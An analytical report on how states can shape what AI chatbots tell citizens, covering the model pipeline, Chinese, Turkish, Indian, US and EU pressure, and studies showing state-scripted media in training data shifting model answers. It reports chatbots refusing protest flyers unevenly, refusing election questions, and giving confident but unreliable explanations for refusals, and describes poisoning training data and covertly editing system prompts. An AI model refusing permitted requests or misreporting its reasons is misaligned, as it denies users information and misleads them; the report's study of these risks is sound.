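# State control of AI-mediated information: assessing the threat to democracy and ranking it against other harms

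## AI systems as a source of political information, and the chain from control to harm

AI-mediated information is information that reaches people through an AI system that writes, selects, summarises or withholds it. These systems are mostly large language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text and produce new text in reply to requests. They power chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek, and generate the summaries that now appear above the links on many search pages. Roughly a quarter of American adults use chatbots daily, according to *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), a report by ISD, a research group that works on extremism and authoritarianism. Some of the questions people ask are political, such as who is standing for election, what a new law does, or whether a march is legal.

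Information control is the use of censorship, propaganda or pressure by those in power to decide what the public can learn, say or organise. Governments have applied it to printers, broadcasters and websites. When it works through AI models, the danger to democracy depends partly on the technology and partly on the condition of the country's courts, press and elections.

### How a model comes to give a political answer

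When a voter asks a chatbot what the governing party has done about hospital waiting times, the reply takes shape in four places, and the same people may not control all of them.

In pre-training, the first stage, a model learns to predict which words come next in a collection of texts, and whatever it can later write about hospitals or political parties derives from those texts. Companies filter the collection beforehand to remove duplicates, personal details and unwanted sites, using keyword lists and classifiers, which are programs that sort text into wanted and unwanted. *Position* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026), a paper on how censors could use AI safety techniques for their own purposes, points out that a model cannot produce information missing from this stage unless someone supplies it later. Tampering at this stage has the deepest effect, but it also costs the most because changing the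 collection means training the model again from scratch.

Post-training then adjusts how the model behaves and what it refuses. In a common method, people rate sample answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the developer tunes the main model towards answers that score well. Written principles can replace the human raters. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), by Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes rewarding answers that fit a list of character traits. One trait is that a reader should not be able to identify the speaker as conservative or liberal. Post-training largely determines whether the voter who asks the hospital question gets a verdict on the government, a balanced list or a polite deflection.

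The system prompt contains standing instructions that the operator gives the model before the user writes anything. An operator can rewrite it in minutes at almost no cost. In the system prompt for its own chat site, Anthropic tells Claude to avoid unsolicited political opinions, but business customers who build on the model may configure it to reflect their own values, within the company's usage policy. Two products running on the same model can therefore treat the hospital question differently. Operators can also add a filter that blocks an answer after the model has written it.

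Retrieval, the fetching of documents for the model to use, comes last. Training data stops at some date, so it doesn't include last month's waiting times. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports a test with more than 600 prompts about that year's US midterm elections, in which Opus 4.7 searched the web 92% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 did so 95% of the time. The other answers relied on older training text. When the model searches, its answer depends on what publishers have put on the web and which pages the search returns.

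Readers cannot tell from a slanted answer alone what caused the slant. The same slanted sentence about waiting times could come from a gap in the training text, a rater's preferences, an instruction in the system prompt or a bad web page.

### One answer, written for one reader

A search engine ranks sources but still shows readers a list of pages that may contradict one another, whereas a chatbot gives them a single finished text. *Safeguarding Access to Reliable Information in the Age of AI* (Şimşek 2026), a background paper for an international partnership of governments, describes AI systems as gatekeepers that select, compress and reframe material before anyone reads it. It cites evidence that people are nearly twice as likely to follow links to sources when Google's AI summaries are absent. People who don't follow the links don't see where the sources disagree.

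A chatbot's answers are also private, so an opposition party cannot read and rebut them as it can a government newspaper. The answers vary with the wording of the question, the language and chance. According to an Associated Press report carried by PBS, researchers who asked ChatGPT whether China is a democracy got different answers in English and Chinese. The English answer was that China is not generally considered one.

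Asking a model to explain its refusals does not help much. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, a study by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about what users may post, collected the reasons that models gave for refusing to write protest flyers. Some refusals cited a general policy against criticising named leaders when the target was Xi Jinping or the Saudi crown prince, but the same model then wrote the flyer against Donald Trump or King Charles without mentioning such a policy. The Board warns that these explanations sound factual but are not reliable.

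Outsiders can put the same question to a model ten thousand times and count the results, an advantage they never had with newspapers. This makes it feasible to estimate the model's tendencies, but it is still very hard to learn what answers voters actually received.

Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt (2025), in *Dutch Warning on Chatbots Echoes Trump Attacks on "Woke AI"*, note that Europeans routinely read highly partisan newspapers, and they ask why a chatbot should meet a stricter standard of neutrality. This is a fair point about slant, especially since a user can press a chatbot for the other side. It is a weaker point about scrutiny, because a chatbot's slant is less visible to the public than a newspaper's. This difference is a better reason to demand disclosure from AI companies than to demand neutrality.

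### What democracy needs from information

*AI and Democracy*, a survey for the Carnegie Endowment (George and Klaus, 2026), lists definitions of democracy that stress direct participation, representative institutions, or social and economic conditions. Almost all of them require that voters can judge the people in office, so voters need to be able to find out what a government did and how it turned out. George and Klaus borrow the term "knowledge basis" for this, and warn that misinformation can alter it.

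Citizens also have to be able to organise. They need to learn that others share a grievance, where a meeting is and what the law allows, and someone has to write the leaflet. State control can hinder this without changing anyone's opinions. If a chatbot refuses to draft a leaflet for someone who already despises the government, that person's opinion stays the same, but one fewer leaflet gets written.

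Political rivals also hold some facts in common, such as who won the last election. In *Protecting democracy from disruptions caused by artificial intelligence*, a report to the parliamentary assembly of the Council of Europe, the continent's main human rights organisation, Bergamini (2026) argues that democracy "cannot survive without some degree of shared reality". Private AI answers strain that shared reality even without a censor, because two neighbours may get different accounts and never find out.

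*DeliberationBench* (2026), a test of how models influence their users' views, adds the concern that influencing people by deceiving them or bypassing their reasoning damages their autonomy, even if no vote changes.

### Four cases of state control

"State control of AI" covers situations with different culprits, victims and remedies, and evidence about one transfers poorly to the others.

**A democratic government influences the answers its own citizens receive from AI.** In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on what he called "woke AI". Roose's *The Chatbot Culture Wars Are Here* reports that the order directs federal agencies to use only AI systems that put "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" first, and that it came shortly after four AI companies had won defence contracts worth as much as $200 million. The same month Missouri's attorney general sent letters threatening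 to investigate several companies if they did not hand over data about alleged political bias in their chatbots. An article in the magazine Persuasion treats his letters as jawboning, a government's use of threats or favours, without a legal order, to change what a company publishes.

This case is hard to identify from the outside because the officials involved describe their actions as correcting bias, which is sometimes true. The Dutch data protection authority warned in October 2025 that chatbots gave skewed voting advice, and Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt thought the warning resembled Trump's complaint. Ball and Hackemann offer a narrower test, which counts an intervention as misuse if it violates internationally recognised human rights, or if it serves a few powerful actors at the expense of users who can neither see nor contest it. Under this test, a demand that chatbots flatter the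 president would clearly be misuse, while a demand that they get polling dates right would not. An order in favour of "neutrality" could be misuse or not, depending on how agencies apply it.

**An authoritarian state's restrictions reach users in democracies.** The Oversight Board asked ten commercial models to write flyers and poems critical of governments and leaders, using an internet address in Australia and mostly servers in the United States. On average, the models refused 14% of requests about countries that permit such criticism and 34% of requests about countries that restrict it. No Thai or Saudi law applied to anyone involved. The Board could not determine the cause, which may be censored training text, deliberate restrictions or over-cautious post-training, and the result may have been unintended. Some of the gap could also be ordinary safety advice, since models that recommended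 against protesting in restrictive countries often cited the danger to the protester.

**A foreign state manipulates answers on purpose.** This case differs from the previous one because the manipulation is intentional and concealed. Bergamini's example is Portal Kombat, a Russian network that French authorities identified in February 2024. It floods the web with false stories, which then end up in training data. She also cites the Romanian presidential election of November 2024, in which the constitutional court annulled the first round after a manipulation campaign on social media, mainly TikTok. The campaign is evidence that a foreign power can reach an election, but it is very little evidence about the answers that models give. George and Klaus report that some observers considered the effects of generative AI on elections up to that point "overblown".

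**A leader uses AI to seize power or to keep it.** Chatbot answers are one of several tools a leader could use for this. Lazar and Cuéllar (2025), in *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience*, observe that the computing power that supports democratic communication also supplies some of the most sophisticated tools of coercion ever built. Bergamini writes that the Chinese authorities already use police reports, surveillance data and social media activity to forecast unrest. According to Ball and Hackemann, Chinese rules from 2023 require AI-generated content to align with "socialist core values" and prohibit content that threatens government authority. A settled autocracy needs such control every day, but an elected leader who refuses to leave office might need it only for a week, while people are asking who won, whether the emergency decree is lawful and where the crowd is meeting. A measure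 that averages chatbot answers over a year would miss control that lasted only a week.

One case can lead to another. If one administration writes a procurement rule to remove bias, a successor with worse intentions can use the same rule, so judging the first case partly means predicting whether the fourth will follow.

### Control by a private owner

Companies can slant their chatbots' answers for their own reasons. Ball and Hackemann write that Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes Grok, announced that he would "fix" outputs he disagreed with, and that the chatbot's tone shifted soon afterwards, apparently through changes to its system prompt. An instruction to be more "politically incorrect" also led Grok to give antisemitic answers and praise Hitler. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that advertising gives companies a financial reason to steer conversations, and that chatbots could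 in time carry sponsored political content.

State control is harder to escape than an owner's control. A user who dislikes Grok can switch to another chatbot, but a state can bind every provider on its territory with one rule and ban those that don't comply. The legal remedies also differ, at least in the United States. Ball and Hackemann expect the constitution to stop the government from imposing censorship mandates, but it may to some extent protect an owner who slants his own product. The main defences against an owner are competition and publicity. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which introduces the company's public rules for how its models should behave, states a preference for AI that is not controlled by a few. A company's statement of intent proves little about its conduct, but outsiders can check the product against published rules.

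Switching providers protects users less than it might seem, because there are only a handful of large ones. An owner may also slant answers because a government wants it, hoping to win a contract or avoid trouble. Media researchers call the older version of this media capture, in which a government controls nominally independent outlets through ownership, money, licences or threats. Whether a given change counts as state control then depends on whether the owner would have made it if the government had wanted nothing, which outsiders can seldom determine. The Oversight Board has urged AI companies to disclose the government requests they receive. This would settle some cases, but not those where an owner does a government a favour without being asked.

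### From lever to lasting damage

For any of these cases to end in serious harm to democracy, a run of things has to happen.

1. A government has a lever over some stage of the process, and uses it.
2. The lever changes the answers, compared with what the model would otherwise have produced.
3. People ask the relevant questions and meet the changed answers.
4. They come to believe something different, or do something different, which includes staying at home.
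5. Institutions weaken: elections, courts, the press or other checks on those in office. The usual term for a gradual decline of this kind is democratic backsliding.
6. The damage lasts beyond the government that caused it. The extreme is lock-in, a political order so stable that later generations cannot change it.

The evidence for these links is uneven. For authoritarian restrictions that reach democracies, the Oversight Board's refusal rates are direct evidence on link 2, but link 1 remains a guess. The reverse is true of the American order, which is a public document whose effect on answers is unknown. Some of the evidence on link 4 comes from older media. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which describes a collection of 118 million state media articles, cites research that associates exposure to state media with less protest, and experiments in which such exposure influenced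 how foreign audiences rated a government's legitimacy and competence. A chatbot that people also consult about many other things may be more or less persuasive than a state broadcaster.

People also disagree about where on the chain harm begins. Şimşek separates process harms, which come from covert, deceptive or bias-exploiting means of influence, from outcome harms such as false beliefs or bad decisions. On the process view, a government that secretly edits answers wrongs citizens as soon as they see those answers, at link 3, even without proof that any vote changed. The wrong stays small on the outcome view until links 4 and 5 hold. Two assessors can therefore agree on every fact and still rank the threat differently.

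The tempting next step is to put a probability on each link and multiply. Done properly this is sound. The probability of the whole chain equals

P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2) × … × P(6 given 1 to 5).

Multiplying the probabilities of the six links without conditioning each on the links before it is correct only if the links are independent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country may be in one of two conditions. With probability 0.2, its government is already bringing courts and media under its control, and each link holds with probability 0.8. With probability 0.8, its institutions are healthy, and each link holds with probability 0.1. Within each condition the links are independent. Averaged over both conditions, each link has a probability of 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.24. Multiplying six of these averages gives 0.24⁶, about 0.0002, or one chance in 5,000. The correct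 probability is 0.2 × 0.8⁶ + 0.8 × 0.1⁶, about 0.052, or one in 19. Multiplying the averages therefore understates the risk by a factor of more than 270, and nearly all of the risk comes from the case where the government is already taking control of courts and media.

There are good reasons to expect the links to be correlated. A government willing to pressure AI companies is probably pressuring judges and broadcasters too. Weakened courts make further pressure easier, so link 5 feeds back into link 1. Where a few companies supply most of the answers, successful pressure on one of them changes a large share of what people read, which ties link 2 to link 3. The estimate for link 5 assumes that links 1 to 4 have already happened, so an assessor who bases it on today's courts has estimated the wrong quantity.

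The links in the chain can also be negatively correlated. Crude interference is the most likely to change answers and the most likely to be noticed, as with Grok, and users who notice may stop trusting the product. Large changes in answers would then go with small changes in belief, and simply multiplying the estimates for each link would overstate the risk. It is sounder to describe a few conditions a country might be in, estimate the links within each, and then weigh the conditions against one another.

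### Who makes the assessment, and for what

Parliaments assess the threat in order to legislate. The draft resolution in Bergamini's report calls on states to ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI, use antitrust law against concentrated power and consider a moratorium on "super AI". It lists surveillance, deepfakes, biased chatbots and runaway machines without ranking them. Regulators have the narrower job of deciding whether a company has broken a rule. The Dutch authority passed its findings on voting advice to the European Commission, which enforces the EU's AI Act, including the Act's duty to mitigate "systemic risks".

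AI companies assess their models to decide what to release and with which safeguards. Anthropic tests for political balance before each launch. Before releasing Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, it also tested whether models could carry out an influence campaign without human prompting. With the safeguards removed, those two completed more than half the tasks. These tests cover partisan slant and misuse by customers, but not government pressure on Anthropic itself. Outside groups fill part of this gap. The Future of Free Speech, a think tank, has ranked six major jurisdictions by how well their AI laws protect expression and tested eight chatbots on lawful but controversial requests.

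Most of these assessors have a stake in the result. A government that judges the danger of state control may be the source of it, and a company that grades its own model has a product to sell. Assessors also need different parts of the chain. A company deciding whether to launch a model can rely on link 2, because it only has to know how the model behaves, but a parliament that wants to protect elections needs some view of links 4 and 5. Funders face the widest comparison, because money spent on monitoring chatbots can't go to preventing pandemics or keeping advanced AI under human control. For them, link 6 matters most, along with a prior choice about whether to count only sudden catastrophes or also slow, structural damage that no single accident causes.

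## How governments put pressure on AI companies

Governments can put pressure on an AI company through its permission to operate, its sales to the state, its advertising claims or its fear of reprisal. Content rules and other direct forms of pressure leave a record that outsiders can compare with the model's answers. Indirect pressure may leave no record, because a company can soften its chatbot's answers after an official complains and never tell anyone why.

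### Content rules in China

Seven Chinese agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services in July 2023. The rules bind anyone who offers a generative AI service to the public in mainland China, including foreign firms, but not companies that develop models without offering them to the public there. A service able to shape public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register its algorithm. Regulators can warn a provider, order corrections or suspend the service.

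The rules demand "socialist core values" but give engineers little guidance on how to comply. In February 2024, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards provided specific tests in a technical document, TC260-003, the forerunner of a national standard that took effect in November 2025. Under the 2024 document, developers must compile at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk. The model must give acceptable answers to 90% of a sample of at least 1,000 of these questions. Developers must also keep two sets of at least 500 questions each, one that the model should refuse and one that it should answer. In samples of at least 300 from each set, the model must refuse at least 95% of the first and no more than 5% of the second.

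The limit on refusals prevents developers from satisfying the 95% rule by making a model refuse every political question. The questions the model must answer include ones about China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so it has to give acceptable answers on these subjects.

The evidence of an effect is stronger for this form of pressure than for any other. Researchers who compare Chinese and foreign models find that the Chinese ones refuse many more questions about Chinese politics. The standard is an obvious explanation, although censored training text probably contributes too.

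### A court order in Turkey and a permit scheme in India

In July 2025, the same week Grok praised Hitler, it posted vulgar insults about President Erdoğan and about Atatürk, the founder of the Turkish republic. Ankara's chief prosecutor opened an investigation, and a court ordered the posts blocked. Yaman Akdeniz, a Turkish specialist in internet law, put their number at about 50. Insulting the president is a crime in Turkey, punishable by up to four years in prison.

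A court can make a newspaper take down an article, but removing a chatbot's answer doesn't stop it from writing the same insult for the next person who asks. An order against a chatbot therefore works mainly as a warning that the state may block the whole service. It is hard to tell whether the Turkish court's warning changed what Grok wrote about Erdoğan. Grok's developer, xAI, was already deleting posts and rewriting its instructions because of the scandal over Grok's posts about Hitler, and would probably have done so anyway.

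India's government tried to control the launch of AI models. In February 2024 a user asked Google's Gemini whether Prime Minister Modi was a fascist, and Gemini replied that some experts had described his policies that way. It was more guarded about Donald Trump and Volodymyr Zelensky, which gave some basis to the complaint of a double standard. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then a junior minister for information technology, said the answer broke India's internet rules and its criminal code. On 1 March his ministry told platforms in an advisory to get the government's explicit permission before offering "under-tested" or unreliable models to Indian users. The ministry also warned them of prosecution if they broke the underlying law.

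Entrepreneurs objected loudly. Chandrasekhar said the advisory was aimed at large platforms, not start-ups, and within two weeks the ministry had replaced it with one that dropped the permission requirement. By then Google had said that it had acted quickly to fix the Modi answer, and on 12 March it announced that Gemini would restrict answers to election questions in India. Government pressure probably did change the answer about Modi. But in December 2023, before the row began, Google had already planned similar limits for the American election, so the advisory may have sped up a change to election answers that was coming anyway.

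### Procurement terms in the United States

President Trump's order on "woke AI", Executive Order 14319, puts pressure on AI companies through government purchasing. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a memo from the White House budget director also known as M-26-04, told federal agencies how to apply the order and gave them until 11 March 2026 to write two principles into their purchasing policies. "Truth-seeking" means that a model prioritizes historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledges uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that developers do not deliberately build in partisan judgments, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

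The memo binds agencies directly and companies only through their contracts. It exempts national-security systems but encourages agencies to apply the principles to them too. An agency can terminate a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. Vought also tells agencies to make the terms "material to eligibility and payment". That wording could expose a vendor that misstates its compliance to triple damages under the False Claims Act, the federal law against defrauding the government.

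Every vendor must supply basic documents, including a usage policy and a model card, which summarises how the developer trained and tested the model. Agencies may also ask for system prompts, filters and the results of political bias tests. They may ask about changes made to comply with the rules of any government other than the US federal government, including China's content rules or a Colorado statute. The answers would be very useful to anyone trying to trace state influence, but agencies don't have to ask, and vendors give the answers to the agency, not the public.

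Agencies do not have to publish test results, so outsiders cannot tell from the contracts whether any answers have changed. Who is affected depends on how vendors comply. The memo treats customisable instructions as a legitimate control, so a vendor could write a special system prompt for federal customers and leave the public product alone. If it changed the model's post-training instead, the change would affect everyone who uses that model.

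### Consumer law

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, can regulate even products that the government never buys. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. On 1 July 2026 the FTC (2026) proposed a policy statement saying that a company could be deceiving its customers if it distorts its model's answers for an ideological purpose it does not disclose. Inside Privacy (2026), a law-firm blog, lists other conduct that worries the agency, such as changing answers under political pressure or to avoid liability under state law. The agency's main example of such a law is Colorado's AI act, which can make developers liable when customers' use of their systems leads to discrimination. The FTC argues that federal law overrides state law where the two conflict.

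A policy statement does not itself impose penalties. BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026) notes that it is normally the least binding kind of guidance an agency can give. To act against a company, the FTC would have to bring a case under Section 5. Such cases usually end in an order, with fines if the company later breaks it.

The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) is not in force. It appears in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, as a proposal without an effective date. Comments closed on 31 July, and in early September PYMNTS's *The FTC Is Coming for AI's Honesty Problem* reported that the agency had not said when it might issue a final version. There is no evidence yet that the statement has changed any AI system's answers. Companies may still adjust their systems in advance, because an FTC investigation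 is expensive even for a company that wins.

### Platform law in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) puts its heaviest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT joined this group as a search engine on 31 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. By January 2027, OpenAI must start to assess and reduce the risks its service poses, including those to elections and fundamental rights. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* (2026) reports that OpenAI will also face a yearly outside audit and have to share data with approved researchers. Fines can reach 6% of a company's worldwide annual revenue.

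The designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, which about 159 million people in the EU use each month by OpenAI's count. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, consider it unsettled whether the duties also cover the many conversations that involve no search. They argue that the chat function could count as a "related system", which OpenAI would then have to include in its risk assessment. They also point out that the law lists harm to media pluralism as a separate risk, so the assessment should cover how ChatGPT chooses and cites its sources.

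The law requires OpenAI to study its own effects and deal with the risks it finds, but does not dictate what ChatGPT writes about a party or a minister. Nobody can measure the results until these duties apply. One foreseeable side effect is that a company facing a large fine over "electoral processes" may decide it is safest for its chatbot to refuse to discuss elections, as Gemini did in India. Voters would then lose a source of information even though no official had asked for that.

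### Retaliation against Anthropic

The Trump administration's dispute with Anthropic was about how the government could use Claude, not about Claude's political answers. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic would not allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage military systems.

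The administration held that a private vendor should not dictate how the military operates. A government that dislikes a supplier's terms can buy elsewhere, but Trump went further. He called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and threatened it with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help while agencies phased out its products. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), three American digital-rights groups, reproduce his post in a joint comment to the FTC.

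Anthropic sued, and in late March Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, granted a preliminary injunction, which suspends a measure while the case continues. She found that the company would probably succeed in showing that the government had punished it for publicly criticising the government's position. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation under another statute, so Anthropic was only partly protected.

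The three groups see a political double standard in how the administration treats AI companies. They note that xAI received a defence contract shortly after the Hitler episode and has faced no FTC action over the episode. The Electronic Frontier Foundation is not a neutral observer, since it had filed a brief about the First Amendment issues in Anthropic's case. The contract is weak evidence, because Anthropic won one of the same size that month. The lack of FTC action is harder to dismiss, because the FTC proposal is about hidden steering and people at xAI had repeatedly altered Grok's behaviour without telling users.

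There is no public evidence that the dispute changed Claude's political answers. If it affected answers at all, it may have done so at other companies, whose executives saw that publicly disagreeing with the president could harm a company.

### The argument over neutrality rules

Supporters of the two American measures start from the fact that users cannot see why a model answers as it does. The FTC argues that AI companies have led people to expect the best answer the technology can give, through advertising and by selling their products as tools for finding things out. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026) reports the agency's claim that people accept AI answers without checking them more than 90% of the time. If a developer secretly trains a model to slant factual answers towards a cause, those people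 are not getting what they thought they had bought.

The FTC's proposal allows for honest mistakes. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that a company can also avoid liability by describing its model's aims truthfully. Vought makes a similar exception for judgments that users can see. On paper, both measures forbid concealment, so a company could still sell an openly conservative or socialist chatbot. Because the FTC also objects to secret changes made under political pressure, its theory would even cover a company that quietly altered answers to please the White House.

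Opposition came from across the political spectrum, according to CyberScoop. The three digital-rights groups argue that there is no neutral model for developers to return to. Post-training always involves choices about what a good answer looks like, so a regulator who demands an undistorted model is demanding different choices. This argument holds for a model's overall character but is weaker for single facts. The groups accept that individual statements can be true or false, and a wrong polling date would be an error however the chatbot was post-trained.

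Other critics doubt the claim about what users expect. Sayyed (2026), in comments published by the think tank TechFreedom, points out that the FTC's own policy on deception requires evidence of what consumers took an implied claim to mean. The 90% figure measures how seldom people check answers, not what they believe about a developer's aims, so it does not provide that evidence. The proposal also quotes xAI advertising Grok as "truth-seeking" and Anthropic advertising Claude as safe and accurate. The three groups reply that these promises differ, which suggests that customers know they are choosing between different products.

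The examples in the two measures come mostly from one side of politics. The executive order lists ideas such as critical race theory and systemic racism as objectionable, and the FTC proposal warns against correcting "historical injustices" and pursuing "equity". In *Comments of Free Press*, Jindia, Benavidez and Wood (2026) call this viewpoint discrimination and argue that a developer who corrects a hiring or lending model for racial bias is doing what civil-rights law has long encouraged, and is not deceiving anyone. The ACLU (2026) objects that companies could become liable for trying to obey state anti-discrimination laws.

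The most serious objection is about who would judge the truth. The three groups note that Trump's nominee for director of national intelligence would not say who won the 2020 election when a senator asked. They add that a later commission could use the same power against a model's answers about vaccines or the climate, and that they would oppose that too. A rule against hidden distortion may be sound in principle but still dangerous if the officials who enforce it have a stake in which answers count as distorted.

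Both sides accept some form of disclosure but disagree about its content. The FTC would have a company announce its ideological objectives. The three groups would rather it publish existing facts, such as the system prompt and the sources of the training data, because this does not force a company to admit to a bias it denies. In a survey they cite, 89% of participants wanted at least some openness about system prompts. Publishing the system prompt would expose an instruction to flatter a president, but outsiders would still have to test the model to find a preference that raters had instilled during post-training.

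### Telling regulation from capture

A rule becomes a tool of capture when those in power can use it to get the answers they want. Five questions help distinguish such rules from others.

1. Is the rule precise enough for a company to know in advance whether an answer breaks it?
2. Is it neutral, so that it would apply in the same way if the political slant were reversed?
3. Are the people who enforce it independent of the politicians who benefit?
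4. Can a company get a court to review a demand before it has to comply?
5. Are the demand and the company's response public?

A rule can meet some of these criteria and still be oppressive. China's standard is public and so precise that it specifies the number of test questions. But it protects one party's authority, its precision makes that control more effective, and no independent court will overrule the regulator on a political matter.

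The FTC proposal and the DSA's treatment of ChatGPT are harder to judge, and the results differ. The FTC proposal does badly on precision, since the FTC concedes in it that "the exact line of what constitutes bias may be difficult to draw". Its examples are not neutral, although its general wording is. It does worse on independence. The president ordered the FTC to write the statement, and the FTC's chairman said that the final policy would advance the president's goal of American dominance in AI. The vote was 2–0 on a commission designed for five members, after Trump had dismissed the two Democrats in 2025.

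A company could challenge an FTC enforcement case in court, but it may have no way to contest the statement itself. Jindia and colleagues warn that the agency could suggest that a product is distorted without taking a final action that a judge could review. The proposal does best on publicity, since the FTC published it and invited comments, but the public would not see what officials tell companies about it in private.

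The DSA is also vague. "Negative effects on electoral processes" could mean a wrong polling date, a slanted summary or an answer that a governing party disliked. But the law names no favoured or disfavoured ideas, and companies can challenge designations and fines in the EU's courts. Audits and researcher access also let outsiders check what the Commission asks for and how OpenAI responds. The DSA is weakest on independence, because the Commission is a political body that also proposes laws and negotiates with foreign governments. However, it does not answer to any single national leader, so a prime minister who disliked ChatGPT's answers could not order the Commission to act.

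The FTC proposal is much closer to capture than the DSA on these tests, although the proposal has not taken effect. This judgment could change. If the FTC finalised its statement and brought its first case against xAI over secret changes to Grok, the charge of partisanship would look weaker. If a Commission official privately urged OpenAI to tone down answers about an opposition party before an election, the audits and court review would be of little use unless someone found out about the request.

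### What the First Amendment stops

US constitutional law treats some threats as censorship even when no official issues an order. In NRA v. Vullo (2024), the National Rifle Association, the country's main gun-rights group, sued Maria Vullo, who had supervised banks and insurers in New York. According to the lawsuit, she told the insurance market Lloyd's that she would be less interested in pursuing its unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that this, if true, violated the First Amendment. Officials may criticise a view and try to persuade companies to drop it, but they may not coerce a company in order to suppress the view. To tell persuasion from coercion, judges look at the official's power over the company, the tone of the message, whether it mentions consequences, and how the company understood the message.

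The Missouri attorney general's letters to AI companies look hard to defend under this standard. He complained that chatbots had ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism, and he threatened the companies with action he had the power to take. A company that sued would have a good argument.

Winning that argument in court may bring little relief. When the NRA's case returned to the lower courts, an appeals court ruled in 2025 that Vullo was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted. Court orders can stop ongoing coercion, but even Anthropic's injunction took about four weeks, and in many disputed elections the decision about who takes office comes sooner than that. Many companies will not sue at all. A firm that hopes for government contracts, or needs permission to export its products, may find it easier to change a system prompt than to sue.

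Users have even less protection. In Murthy v. Missouri (2024), two states and five social media users sued, claiming that the Biden administration had pressed platforms to remove posts, many about Covid-19. The Supreme Court rejected the case 6–3 without deciding whether the pressure was illegal. It held that the plaintiffs lacked standing, the right to bring a case, because they had not tied the removal of their own posts to particular officials or shown that they were likely to suffer the same harm again. The platforms had their own reasons to remove such posts and had begun doing so before the officials intervened.

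Someone who receives a slanted answer from a chatbot would find this even harder. The users in Murthy knew that their posts had disappeared, but a chatbot user seldom knows what the model would otherwise have written, let alone which official to blame.

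## How state influence gets into a model's answers

A government can try to change a chatbot's answers through the training text, post-training, the system prompt or retrieval. Even a government with no power over the AI company can try to influence the training text and retrieval, because if it publishes enough on the open web, its material may end up in a model's training data or search results. The company controls post-training and the system prompt, so a government has to order, pay or threaten the company to change them.

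| Entry point | What changes | Who can change it | How fast | How visible | Does it travel with copies of the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | What the model has read about a subject | The developer, and anyone who publishes on a large scale | Months to years | Hardly at all, unless the data are open | Yes |
| Post-training | Tone, opinions and refusals | The developer | Days to weeks | Only through testing | Yes, but later training can undo some of it |
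| System prompt | Instructions for one product | The operator | Minutes | Only if the operator publishes it or it leaks | No |
| Retrieval | The documents the model reads before it answers | Publishers, search companies and the operator | Hours to days | Often, through citations | No |

### Training data

The most thorough evidence on training data is *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a set of six studies published in Nature in May. It concludes that governments that control their domestic press have already changed what models write about them, probably without intending to. Five of the studies are about China, where the researchers could trace the state's own wording.

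The researchers started from two collections of what they call state-coordinated media. One contained about 530,000 newspaper articles that followed central government scripts, and the other about 200,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas. In the first study, they looked for runs of words from these articles in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training dataset built from a huge public archive of web pages. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, matched. The share was higher among documents that mentioned leaders or political institutions, ranging from 3% to 24% depending on the keyword.

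Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. Most of the wording had spread to other pages, so a developer who excluded official sites would still train on it. When the researchers searched for copied text from Chinese-language Wikipedia in the same way, the matching documents outnumbered those with Wikipedia text by 12 to 1. They also report a ratio of 41 to 1 against documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia itself, but that comparison is a little unfair because it sets copied wording from anywhere on the web against pages from a single site.

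AI companies rarely disclose their training data, so the second study tested whether commercial models had been trained on such material. The researchers took 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media and gave several GPT and Claude models the first half of each. The models reproduced the second half, at least approximately, for 3% to almost 10% of the phrases. The rates were no higher for phrases common on ordinary Chinese web pages. This is good evidence that the state's wording appeared many times in the training data, but it does not show that the wording affected the models' political answers.

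The third study tested that directly by changing a model's training data. It used Llama 2 13b, a small Meta model that anyone can download and retrain, and which had been trained on very little Chinese. The researchers trained separate copies on scripted news, other state-controlled news on the same topics, or ordinary Chinese web pages, then gave every copy the same post-training in English. After only 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's in almost 80% of comparisons. The original model answered that China was an autocratic country, but after training on 64,000 scripted articles it answered that China was a democracy.

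All three kinds of text pushed the answers in the government's favour, with scripted news pushing them furthest, so part of the shift came from training on Chinese text of any kind. The experiment also doesn't show how large the effect would be in commercial models. Recent training tends to affect a model more than earlier training, and Llama was trained on the scripted articles last, just before post-training. A commercial developer would mix them with trillions of other words.

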